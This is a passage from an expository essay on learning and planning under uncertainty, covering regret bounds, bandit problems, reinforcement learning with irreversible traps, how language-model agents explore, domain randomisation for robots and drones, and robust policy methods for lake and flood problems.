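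Suppose η = 0.1 and three strategies lose 1, 0.5 and 0 in every round. Their probabilities are 32, 33 and 35 per cent after one round, and about 1, 8 and 92 per cent after fifty.

The total of the weights limits the regret. It starts at N, the number of strategies. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, the total after that round is at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was before. So if L is the learner's expected loss over T rounds, the final total is at most N × exp(−ηL + Tη²/8). But the total can't be less than the weight of the best strategy, which is exp(−ηL*) if that strategy lost L*. Taking logarithms gives

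L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/T), and the limit is then

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N),

as *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. For 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is 0.074 and the regret is at most 186, or 1.9 per cent of the largest possible loss.

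The proof holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past. An adversary who knows the weights can choose the losses every day, as long as he can't see which strategy the learner is about to draw. If he makes every strategy lose heavily, the best one does badly too, and the learner's regret is measured against that one.

The 186 is the average regret over the learner's random draws. By the formula in *Distribution Learning Meets Graph Structure Sampling* (2024), the regret in a single run has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 338.

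The limit on regret rises slowly as strategies are added, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand strategies to a million raises it from 186 to 263. Having few rounds is a much bigger problem. A planner who makes one decision a year for 50 years has a limit of 13, which is 26 per cent of the largest possible loss.

Regret is even smaller when the learner only has to work out which forecaster to trust. Suppose 1,000 models each give probabilities for what will happen in each round, and a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what did happen. The learner gives each model a starting weight of 1/1,000, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and forecasts with the weighted average. This average gives any sequence of events at least a thousandth of the probability that the best model gave it, so the learner's regret is never more than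 ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many rounds there are. As before, the learner does almost as well as the best model on the list, but that model may still forecast badly.

### Seeing only the result of one's own choice

A doctor who gives a patient one treatment doesn't find out how the patient would have responded to another. Theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Someone facing a bandit problem must sometimes choose an option that looks worse to find out whether it is.

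Foster and Rakhlin give an example of a learner who explores too little. One choice always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 three-quarters of the time and otherwise 0. The learner tries each once and then always takes the one with the higher average. A quarter of the time, the better choice gives 0 on its first try, and the learner never goes back to it. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner then earns about 2,500 less reward than the better choice would give on average.

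The *upper-confidence-bound* rule avoids this by giving less-tried choices the benefit of the doubt. In each round, the learner picks the choice with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln(2KT²/δ)/n),

where K is the number of choices, n is how often the learner has tried this one, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than the added amount.

Suppose there are two treatments, 10,000 patients and a δ of 5 per cent. Treatment A has an average of 0.60 over 400 patients, and treatment B has 0.45 over 100. Their scores are 0.94 and 1.13, so the doctor gives B. If B's average stays at 0.45, its score falls below A's once 192 patients in total have received it, and the doctor returns to A. A choice with a high score is either good or has been tried little. If it has been tried little, each further try lowers its score unless the results are good.

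Some of this exploration is unavoidable. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, recount that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea of an upper confidence bound in 1985 and also proved the first lower limit on regret. If a rule does well in every problem of this kind, then over a long run it must try each inferior choice about

ln T / D

times or more, where D measures how easily data can distinguish that choice from the best one. For treatments that cure 50 and 60 per cent of patients, D is 0.0204. Over 10,000 patients, the doctor must give the worse treatment to about 450 of them, which means about 45 fewer cures. Over a million patients, the figures rise only to about 680 and 68.

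Lai and Robbins's result holds the number of choices, K, fixed while the number of rounds, T, grows without limit. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows that the result is a reliable guide to the rule's regret only if the best choice's average reward exceeds every other's by much more than √(K ln T/T) standard deviations of the reward. With 1,000 choices and 10,000 rounds, the gap would have to be much more than 0.96 standard deviations, which few real problems would have.

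For such problems, the best possible rule has a worst-case regret that grows as √(KT). Ignoring constants, that is 3,162 in this example, or 0.32 per round. The constants matter, however, and *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) cites a proven minimum of one-twentieth of that figure, or 158. Foster and Rakhlin's guarantee for the upper-confidence-bound rule has an extra logarithmic factor that takes it above 10,000, which is too large to be informative here, though a refined version of the rule removes the factor.

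Comparing growth rates is fairer with the constants left out of both. When the learner sees every result, regret grows as √(T ln N), which is 0.026 per round for 1,000 strategies. Seeing only one result makes regret twelve times as high. Allowing a million strategies instead of a thousand raises it by only 41 per cent when the learner sees every result. With 1,000 strategies, a learner who sees only one result per round would need about 2.5 million rounds to bring regret down to 0.02 per round.

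An adversary adds less to regret than missing feedback does. In the *Exp3* algorithm, the learner uses exponential weights, divides each observed loss by the probability of making that choice, and records zero for the others. If a choice has a 10 per cent chance of being made and would lose 0.6, the learner records a loss of 6 one time in ten and zero otherwise, which averages to the true 0.6. The regret grows as √(KT ln K) even if an adversary has set all the losses in advance. With K = 1,000 choices, this is 2.6 times the rate without an adversary.

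These rates are for problems in which the result of one choice gives no information about the others. A doctor who learns that a 50-milligram dose works well can reasonably expect the same of 55 milligrams, and so can learn faster. A planner with an accurate simulator can learn faster still by calculating the results the other choices would have had.

### Tasks with many steps

The electricity company starts each day afresh, but a reservoir operator's release today determines how much water is left tomorrow. *Reinforcement learning* deals with problems like the reservoir operator's by describing the situation as a *state*, which changes with each action. A bandit problem is the special case with a single state, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

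Suppose a task has S states, A possible actions and H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The learner attempts it n times, starting again after each attempt. Apart from constants and logarithms, the best achievable worst-case regret is √(H³SAn), if the effects of an action can differ from step to step. As a share of the largest possible reward, this is

√(HSA/n).

With one state and one step, it reduces to the bandit rate. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the learner would need 50 million attempts to bring it down to 2 per cent.

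A reservoir with a hundred possible water levels is a small problem. In larger problems, a learner has to generalise from states it has visited to those it hasn't, and Foster and Rakhlin describe the theory of how to do this over many steps as unfinished. Even if the learner starts with a set of models that includes the correct one, a manageable number of attempts may not be enough. Foster and Rakhlin also say it is unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice.

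### When the best strategy changes

If customers buy electric cars, the electricity company's best buying rule may change. Matching the best single rule over 27 years would then be a poor result. The company can instead compare itself with the best sequence of rules that switches at most C times. In principle, it could treat each such sequence as a separate strategy and apply exponential weights to all of them. These are the limits for 1,000 rules and 10,000 days.

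| Switches allowed | Regret is at most | Share of largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 875 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 7,100 | 71% |
| Every day | 18,600 | No guarantee |

The last row compares the company with someone who knows the best rule for each day in advance. The limit in that row is higher than the most the company could lose, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is useful when the best rule changes a few times a decade, but of little use when it changes every few weeks.

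*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives practical methods that don't require listing all these sequences, which no computer could do. Their regret is within a factor of about √(ln T) of the best achievable.

Change also adds more regret when the learner sees only one result at a time, because old results go out of date and it has to keep retrying choices it had rejected. If there are K choices and their average rewards move by a total of V over T rounds, the lowest achievable regret relative to always making the best current choice grows as (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With 10 choices, 10,000 rounds and a total movement of 1, that is 0.10 per round, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.03 if nothing changes.

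### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these guarantees assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The green button gives a reward of 0.6 a day. The red button either gives 1 a day or breaks the machine for good, and the learner has no evidence about which. Over 10,000 days, the learner forgoes 4,000 by never pressing red if red is the better button, and 6,000 by pressing it on the first day if it breaks the machine.

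A learner that presses red with probability p has an expected regret of 4,000(1 − p) if red is good and 6,000p if it is bad. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.4, where both are 2,400. Waiting before pressing red doesn't help, because the learner finds out nothing about it in the meantime. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.24 per day, however long the machine could have run. The upper-confidence-bound rule does much worse because it tries every button once, which breaks the machine within two days if red is bad.

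*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Most theorists rule traps out by assuming that the learner can always recover or start again. Others compare the learner only with what was still possible from the states it reached. By that standard, a learner that has broken the machine it operates, for example, is judged to be performing perfectly, because no other learner could earn anything from the broken machine either.

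A learner can also ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor who shows on request what he would do. They measure regret by the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. An ordinary guarantee that average regret falls towards zero is too weak for this, because even an extra risk of 0.01 per cent a day adds up to a 63 per cent chance of disaster over 10,000 days.

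One proof shows that in some problems, a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor never would, unless it keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate forever. The learner can do better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

Suppose a program reads X-rays under a doctor's supervision. It uses exponential weights to learn the doctor's decisions and proposes one for each new image. If the doctor made the same decision about a very similar image, the program acts on its proposal. Otherwise it asks the doctor. The weights limit the number of wrong proposals, and the similarity test limits the harm from each. As the number of images grows, both the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of images the program asks about approach zero.

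Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to learners that must also earn high rewards. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state but then acts independently, so if the learner breaks the machine, every lost day counts towards its regret. They prove that average regret and the rate of asking still fall to zero, both roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 10 per cent after 10,000 rounds with one dimension and 66 per cent with ten. With ten dimensions, halving that figure takes about four million times as many rounds.

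Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has. Starting with a record of the mentor's past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions it has to ask. But the algorithm is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. That is enough when a doctor supervises a program, but it gives little protection in situations no mentor understands.

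### How well language models explore

Language models have a great deal of prior knowledge, which can improve their choices or mislead them. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested this by giving the choices in a bandit problem names that either hinted at the best one or pointed to a worse one. These results are from the ninth turn with three choices, and a regret of 0 is perfect.

| Model | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Choices tried, misleading names |
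|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

Qwen followed the names as if they were a forecast, which worked perfectly when they were right. Gemini tried nearly all the choices whether the names were helpful or misleading. It did 0.13 worse than Qwen when they were helpful and 0.52 better when they were misleading, so exploring was the better policy if the chance of misleading names was above 20 per cent. In a version about clothing, OLMo never tried a second choice when the names were misleading, and its regret was 1.00.

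Training can reduce regret without making a model explore more. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models did better at bandit problems after imitation or reinforcement learning, but mainly because they became better at exploiting what they already knew. A model trained this way could still give up on a good choice if it gives poor results early on, like Foster and Rakhlin's greedy learner. An agent that can run code could apply the upper-confidence-bound rule directly, at least where someone has already listed the choices.

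*Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in three environments for up to 100 steps without giving them a task, and measured their coverage, meaning how much they discovered. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, averaged 22 and 29 per cent, and often repeated themselves or stopped early. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks lowered its coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent whose score stopped improving with further training because it kept repeating actions that had failed.

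Agents can also explore badly when they consult one another. In one experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), ten agents each held different information, and the agent holding the relevant facts changed at random. The agents tended to keep asking the same peer and did worse than if they had picked peers at random.

Researchers disagree about whether finding information is the main difficulty. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concludes that agents' understanding of their environment suffers more from too little exploration than from failures of memory. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents consistently found useful information they hadn't expected and then ignored it. Both can be true, since an agent may explore too little and also ignore what it finds. Many of these figures come from small models, so they are weak evidence about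 the strongest systems of late 2026.

The drop in Qwen3-4B's coverage suggests that the problem comes partly from what developers reward. They usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, and an agent that explores first takes more steps, even if what it finds would help with the next task.

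## Training one policy across many simulated environments

A real robot that has to fall a thousand times to learn to walk will probably break before it learns. Engineers therefore do most of the training in simulators, where a fall uses only computing time. The training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot has observed to what it does next. But no simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy that works in one simulator may depend on that simulator's errors. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulator and robot the *reality gap*.

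*Domain randomisation* is a way to cross the gap without measuring everything precisely. Engineers choose the quantities they are unsure of, such as weight or friction, and set a range for each. The simulator draws new values from these ranges at the start of every practice attempt. The training algorithm adjusts a single policy to do well across all the attempts, and the engineers then run that policy on the real robot. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) lists the ranges for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Some of those ranges are shown below.

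| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of the trunk | 2 kg lighter to 5 kg heavier |
| Centre of mass | up to 10 cm off in each direction |
| Mass of each body part | 90 to 110% of the standard value |
| Friction | 0.1 to 1.1 |

One attempt might simulate a heavy robot on ice and the next a light robot on rubber.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose the simulator can produce M environments, and let V(π, m) be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment m. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average,

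[V(π, 1) + V(π, 2) + … + V(π, M)]/M.

Training one policy across many simulated environments applies Laplace's rule to policies, so the result depends on how the engineers sample the environments. In an invented example, a robot takes ten steps across a floor that may be grippy or slippery. A fast stride earns 10 points a step on a grippy floor but makes the robot fall at once and earn nothing on a slippery one. A careful stride earns 6 points a step on either floor.

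| Policy | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average if 50% are slippery | Average if 20% are slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Careful | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Training on equal numbers of slippery and non-slippery floors favours the careful stride over the fast one. If only 20 per cent of the training floors are slippery, it favours the fast stride, and the robot falls whenever the real floor is slippery.

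A planner who can't accept that can optimise for the worst case instead, as Wald's rule does. The standard model of a task with many steps is a *Markov decision process*, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the planner has a set of possible environments and maximises the reward in the worst of them. Here the planner would choose the careful stride, however rare slippery floors are.

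Finding the best worst-case policy is very hard in general, because the environment that is worst for one part of the task may not be worst for the whole. Theorists usually make the problem solvable by assuming *rectangularity*, which means that an imaginary opponent can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. The planner can then work backwards from the last step with

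V(s) = maxₐ minₚ [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′)V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and p ranges over the possible probabilities of the next state s′ after that action.

Rectangularity can make the planner too cautious. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then push a box. On a slippery floor the ramp takes 10 seconds and the box 4, and on a grippy floor the ramp takes 4 and the box 10. The job takes 14 seconds on either floor. Under rectangularity, the opponent can make the floor slippery for the ramp and grippy for the box, so the worst case is 20 seconds. If an alternative always took 16 seconds, the planner would choose it, although it is slower on both floors. Domain randomisation avoids this problem when the simulator draws one value for friction and keeps it for the whole attempt.

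### From coloured blocks to a robot hand

Some early work was on vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. They used only simulated images and did not try to make them realistic. Each image had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lights, up to ten other objects and a slightly different camera position. On 480 real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using two of these detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

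Variety in the training images mattered more than realism. Accuracy fell sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. When Tobin and colleagues left objects other than the target out of the training images, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

Touch is harder to simulate than sight. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions. They varied the block's size by 5 per cent either way, friction by 30 per cent and masses by 50 per cent. They also added observation noise, delays, small random forces and other effects that the simulator lacked. To see which of these changes helped, they trained separate policies without some of them and tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. A trial ended after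 50 successful rotations or at the first failure.

| Left out of training | Median rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| Observation noise | 8.5 |
| Variation in physical quantities | 2 |
| Added effects, such as delays | 2 |
| All of these | 0 |

The policy trained with full randomisation reached a median of 50 in simulation, and much of the gap between simulation and reality therefore remained. Randomisation also greatly increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task, from about 3 years in a single environment to about 100 years for the same level of performance with full randomisation.

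The team had set these ranges by hand, which took months of adjustment. A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated the process in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, starts with one simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. It repeatedly sets one quantity to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and counts the policy's successes. The range widens if the average count is above an upper threshold and narrows if it is below a lower one. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although real gravity is about 9.8 everywhere on Earth.

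The researchers tested the new policies on the block task first.

| Policy | Median rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 2 |
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days of training | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days of training | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 42 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because those policies had the same training time and computing power. The last policy had both wider ranges and much more training, so its lead doesn't show how much the ranges alone contributed.

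Ordinary software worked out the moves for the Rubik's cube, and the hand only had to carry them out. The best policy completed the hardest sequence, 26 quarter turns, in two of ten trials with a cube that contained sensors. It had trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

### Memory instead of compromise

The robot on the unknown floor can take its first step carefully, feel whether its foot slips, and then use the better stride for the other nine steps. This earns 96 points on a grippy floor and 60 on a slippery one. If the floor is grippy, the robot earns only 4 points less than if it had planned for a grippy floor from the start, whereas using the careful stride throughout would lose 40. Over 100 steps, it would still lose only 4 points out of 1,000.

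To do this, the policy needs memory, because a robot that observes only its present position can't detect that it slipped a moment ago. For some systems, memory is essential. Suppose a cart tends to drift away from its target and its motor may be wired either way round. A controller that pushes in proportion to the cart's present distance from the target will drive it further away under one wiring. A controller with memory can push, measure which way the cart moves and correct itself. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no fixed linear rule based on the current state can stabilise, but that a controller using a short history can.

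Andrychowicz and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on the real hand. The policy with memory had a median of 13 rotations, and two without it had medians of 3.5 and 3. But they ran these tests at different times, and the median for the policy with memory later fell from 13 to 2 when the equipment changed, so a difference this large could have causes other than memory.

Memory can also help in ways unrelated to identifying the environment. *Dexterous Functional Grasping* (2023) found that a policy with memory did better partly because it could infer finger speed, which the hand's sensors didn't report. The 2018 policy had no direct measurements of speed either, but in simulation without randomisation it did no better than a policy without memory. The missing speeds therefore probably don't explain its advantage when the environment varied.

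The best evidence that these policies identify their environment comes from examining their internal memory. After the 2018 policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could predict from its memory, correctly in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In 10,000 simulated trials with the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues found that the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flips were slower and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, though the policy never fully recovered.

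### A limit on what the policy loses

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much worse a policy with memory trained by domain randomisation can be than the best policy for the real environment. They begin with a simple policy that tries informative actions, rules out environments that don't fit the results, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. Suppose this simple policy gets at most C less reward than the best policy for each of the M environments. Domain randomisation returns the policy with the highest average reward, so that policy's shortfalls across all the environments add up to at most M × C. No shortfall can be negative, so the one in the real environment is also at most M × C.

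This argument also shows that the policy with the best average can do badly in the real environment. If there are 100 environments and C is 2, that policy could lose nothing in 99 of them and 200 in the real one.

When the environments are hard to tell apart, the simple policy has to learn as it goes, and Chen and colleagues use regret bounds for learning in a real environment to limit its losses. Over H steps, the randomised policy's loss is then at most proportional to

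D√(M³H ln(MH)),

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore approaches zero as the task gets longer. If every pair of environments differs clearly somewhere, the total loss grows even more slowly, roughly as the cube of the logarithm of H.

The guarantee is weak for tasks of ordinary length. With 100 environments and a D of 10, and ignoring constants, the limit falls below the largest possible loss only after about 2.6 billion steps. At the robot hand's rate of about 12 decisions a second, that would take seven years.

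Real ranges are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible environments. The main part of the limit is then divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. If engineers double the ranges of ten independent quantities, that probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, and this part of the limit rises by the same factor. The actual loss may rise far less, but the formula shows why widening every range to be safe is risky.

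The proof assumes that the real environment is one of those in the simulator and that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. If the agent can't recover, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, as it did for the learner whose machine could break permanently. The proof also assumes that training finds the policy with the best average, which real training may not do.

### One network for two drones

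Measuring what a general policy gives up requires comparing it with specialists on the same machine. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Net to Rule Them All* with two racing drones, a 3-inch model and a 5-inch model with about twice the thrust for its weight. They trained one general network on ranges of physical parameters that covered both drones. They also trained specialists for each drone, varying its measured parameters by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Every network flew a figure-of-eight course through seven gates and was rewarded mainly for fast progress. The table gives average rewards from 1,000 simulated flights and three real ones.

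| Network | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 65 | 49 | 77 | 61 |
| Specialist, 30% | 60 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| Specialist, 20% | 69 | 56 | 88 | 71 |
| Specialist, 10% | 78 | 60 | 93 | 72 |
| Specialist, 0% | 79 | 8 | 99 | 13 |

In the real flights, the general network scored 17 per cent lower than the best specialist on the small drone and 15 per cent lower on the large one. But it could fly both, while the specialists crashed in nearly every simulated flight on the drone they weren't trained for.

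The specialists with no variation are the forecast-optimal plans here because they were trained only on each drone's measured values. In simulation, where those values are right by construction, the general network performed 18 per cent worse than these specialists on the small drone and 23 per cent worse on the large one. Specialists trained with 10 per cent variation performed only 1 and 7 per cent worse. In the real flights, the specialists with no variation soon stopped passing through the gates, while those with 10 per cent earned the highest rewards. A little randomisation therefore improved real flights greatly for a small loss in simulation, even though engineers had just measured the drones.

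The size of the loss depends on the drone and on what the general network is compared with. The network flew the large drone through 46 gates in 12 seconds, against about 48 for the best specialist, a loss of 5 per cent. On the small drone it passed 31 gates and the best specialist about 39, a loss of 20 per cent. The specialists weren't optimal either. The fastest lap for the large drone took 1.9 seconds in reality and 1.6 in simulation, against a mathematical optimum of 1.07 that ignored air resistance. The general network's loss would therefore be larger if it were compared with the best possible controller.

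Ferede and colleagues found no clear improvement when they gave the network memory by adding recent actions or states to its inputs. Memory should have reduced the loss, since a network that can tell which drone it is flying doesn't need to compromise. Giving it the drone's true characteristics didn't clearly help either. Networks trained for one drone did better, so those characteristics must be useful, and I suspect the network didn't learn to use them. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or different settings might help.

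### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

*FADA* (2026) reports that domain randomisation is now standard for humanoid robots, but that broad randomisation ranges often make policies too conservative. For example, a robot trained to stay upright on ice may take short, stiff steps on carpet. Giving the policy memory helps only if it can identify the surface before the robot falls.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a humanoid robot by measuring how far its forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with intermediate ones, which the researchers had adjusted for that robot.

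Engineers disagree about how much randomisation they need. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) found that varying many quantities made robots more stable when they copied human movements, while an earlier system for the same task, BeyondMimic, kept variation to a minimum. The useful amount presumably depends on how well engineers know the robot and which quantities they vary. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid that steered by camera succeeded in 41 per cent of simulated walks under changing light and camera positions. Varying the camera in training raised this to 48 per cent, varying the lighting raised it to 87, and varying both raised it to 90.

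*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real robot may lie outside the ranges. Wider ranges also don't help with an effect that the simulator leaves out. The robot hand sometimes failed because the block caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid developed stiff ankles that caused no trouble on the simulator's flat ground but made the real robot stumble when its foot landed at an unusual angle. The researchers then added rough ground to the training, but they knew to do so only because the real robot had stumbled, a failure that does little harm.

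Broad training can give some protection against effects nobody simulated. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy could still turn the cube, although it had not trained for any of this. But they didn't measure how much worse it did, and these disturbances may have resembled the varied friction and random forces it had trained with.

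Another option is to learn more about the real robot. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a simulated robot fell over with its default settings but walked much like the real one after researchers fitted its motor settings to real movements. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) trains robots to move in ways that reveal the properties of their own bodies. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), engineers record a limited amount of a robot's real movement, use it to train a model of that robot and then continue training the policy inside the model. They used this method to adapt a two-legged robot to physical changes outside its original training ranges.

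Measurements go out of date as parts wear or engineers replace them, which may be why the 2018 policy did so badly a year later. Engineers who rely on measurements therefore have to repeat them, and the drone flights suggest they should keep some randomisation even when the measurements are new.

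## What robust and adaptive plans gave up in policy studies

Engineers could compare a general network with a specialist one by flying racing drones round the same course and counting the gates each one passed. Researchers who compare public plans have to rely almost entirely on simulations, but in a simulation they can work out the best plan for each future and measure the other plans against it.

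### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple model of a village beside a clean lake. Many villagers want development, which would add pollution. Lempert and Collins write, in a description quoted in the course notes *Lab 4*, that a small increase in pollution past some level can turn such a lake cloudy suddenly and sometimes irreversibly. The villagers don't know what that level is.

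The study compared three approaches to robustness with a precautionary strategy and the strategy with the highest expected utility. The first robust approach gives up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, the second looks for acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three led to similar strategies.

In an invented version of this problem, each tonne of pollution a year brings the village 1 million in income, and a clear lake is worth 10 million a year. If pollution exceeds the threshold, the village loses the clear lake for good. The table gives the yearly benefit in millions.

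| Pollution allowed | Threshold 4 tonnes | Threshold 6 tonnes | Threshold 8 tonnes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 tonnes | 14 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| 6 tonnes | 6 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 tonnes | 8 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

If the forecast threshold is 8 tonnes, the price of robustness for the 4-tonne plan is 4 million a year, or 22 per cent. Assuming the other two thresholds are equally likely, the village should still prefer that plan unless it thinks the forecast has at least a 60 per cent chance of being right. Banning pollution protects the lake no better than the 4-tonne plan and earns 4 million less in every future.

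Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has a rich enough set of options. With too few options, there may be no good compromise to choose, whatever decision rule the planner uses. If the village could choose only between no pollution and 8 tonnes, for example, it would have to give up all the development or risk losing the lake.

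Their cost measure is regret. *Lecture 04* (2025), another set of course notes, gives a version of their formula in which regret is a difference in the present value of expected utility.

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, studied this tradeoff in a standard model of the climate and the economy. They called a strategy robust if it gave up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. This loss resembles the price of robustness, but it is measured against the best plan under a set of probabilities instead of the best plan for a single forecast. A planner who rejects those probabilities therefore has no reason to accept the estimated loss.

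According to *The Lake Problem*, a list of studies, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that people who maximise expected utility can make a lake collapse periodically when they are unsure of its pollution threshold. This might happen because they take each year of clear water as evidence that the lake can absorb more pollution.

### Info-gap theory and climate policy

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory measures a plan's robustness by how far the truth can be from the best estimate before the plan's results become unacceptable. The most robust plan tolerates the largest error.

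The main criticism of info-gap theory is that it tests only *local* robustness, meaning robustness to small changes around an initial estimate. Moshe Sniedovich makes this objection in one of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010). Suppose a town expects 500 millimetres of rain a year. Plan X works if rainfall is between 350 and 650 millimetres, and plan Y works between 100 and 620. X tolerates an error of 150 millimetres in either direction and Y only 120, so X ranks higher under info-gap theory. But Y works over a range of 520 millimetres, compared with 300 for X, and would still work in a severe drought. X is a sensible choice if the town trusts its estimate to within 150 millimetres, but under deep uncertainty it has no estimate that reliable.

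Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues compared info-gap theory with RDM in a 2012 article. They used both methods to evaluate the same greenhouse gas emissions paths, given a possible climate threshold, according to the draft abstract reproduced in another of Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) describe the two sets of results as fairly similar but not identical. So the criticism can be right in principle but make little difference to a particular decision.

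Robust methods don't always agree, however. Kwakkel and colleagues also review two studies that found substantial differences between plans from info-gap theory and robust optimisation. Another study compared RDM with economic optimisation and got quite different results. When two robust methods agree, planners learn that the choice of method matters little for that problem, but they still don't know how much either plan gives up.

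### Two methods on one imaginary river

Kwakkel and colleagues applied RDM and adaptive pathways to floods on the Waas, the imaginary Dutch river. They considered 20 options, from higher dikes to houses on stilts. The futures combined, among other things, 30 records of river flow, seven patterns of land use and errors of up to 10 per cent in dike strength and flood damage. Each simulation covered a century.

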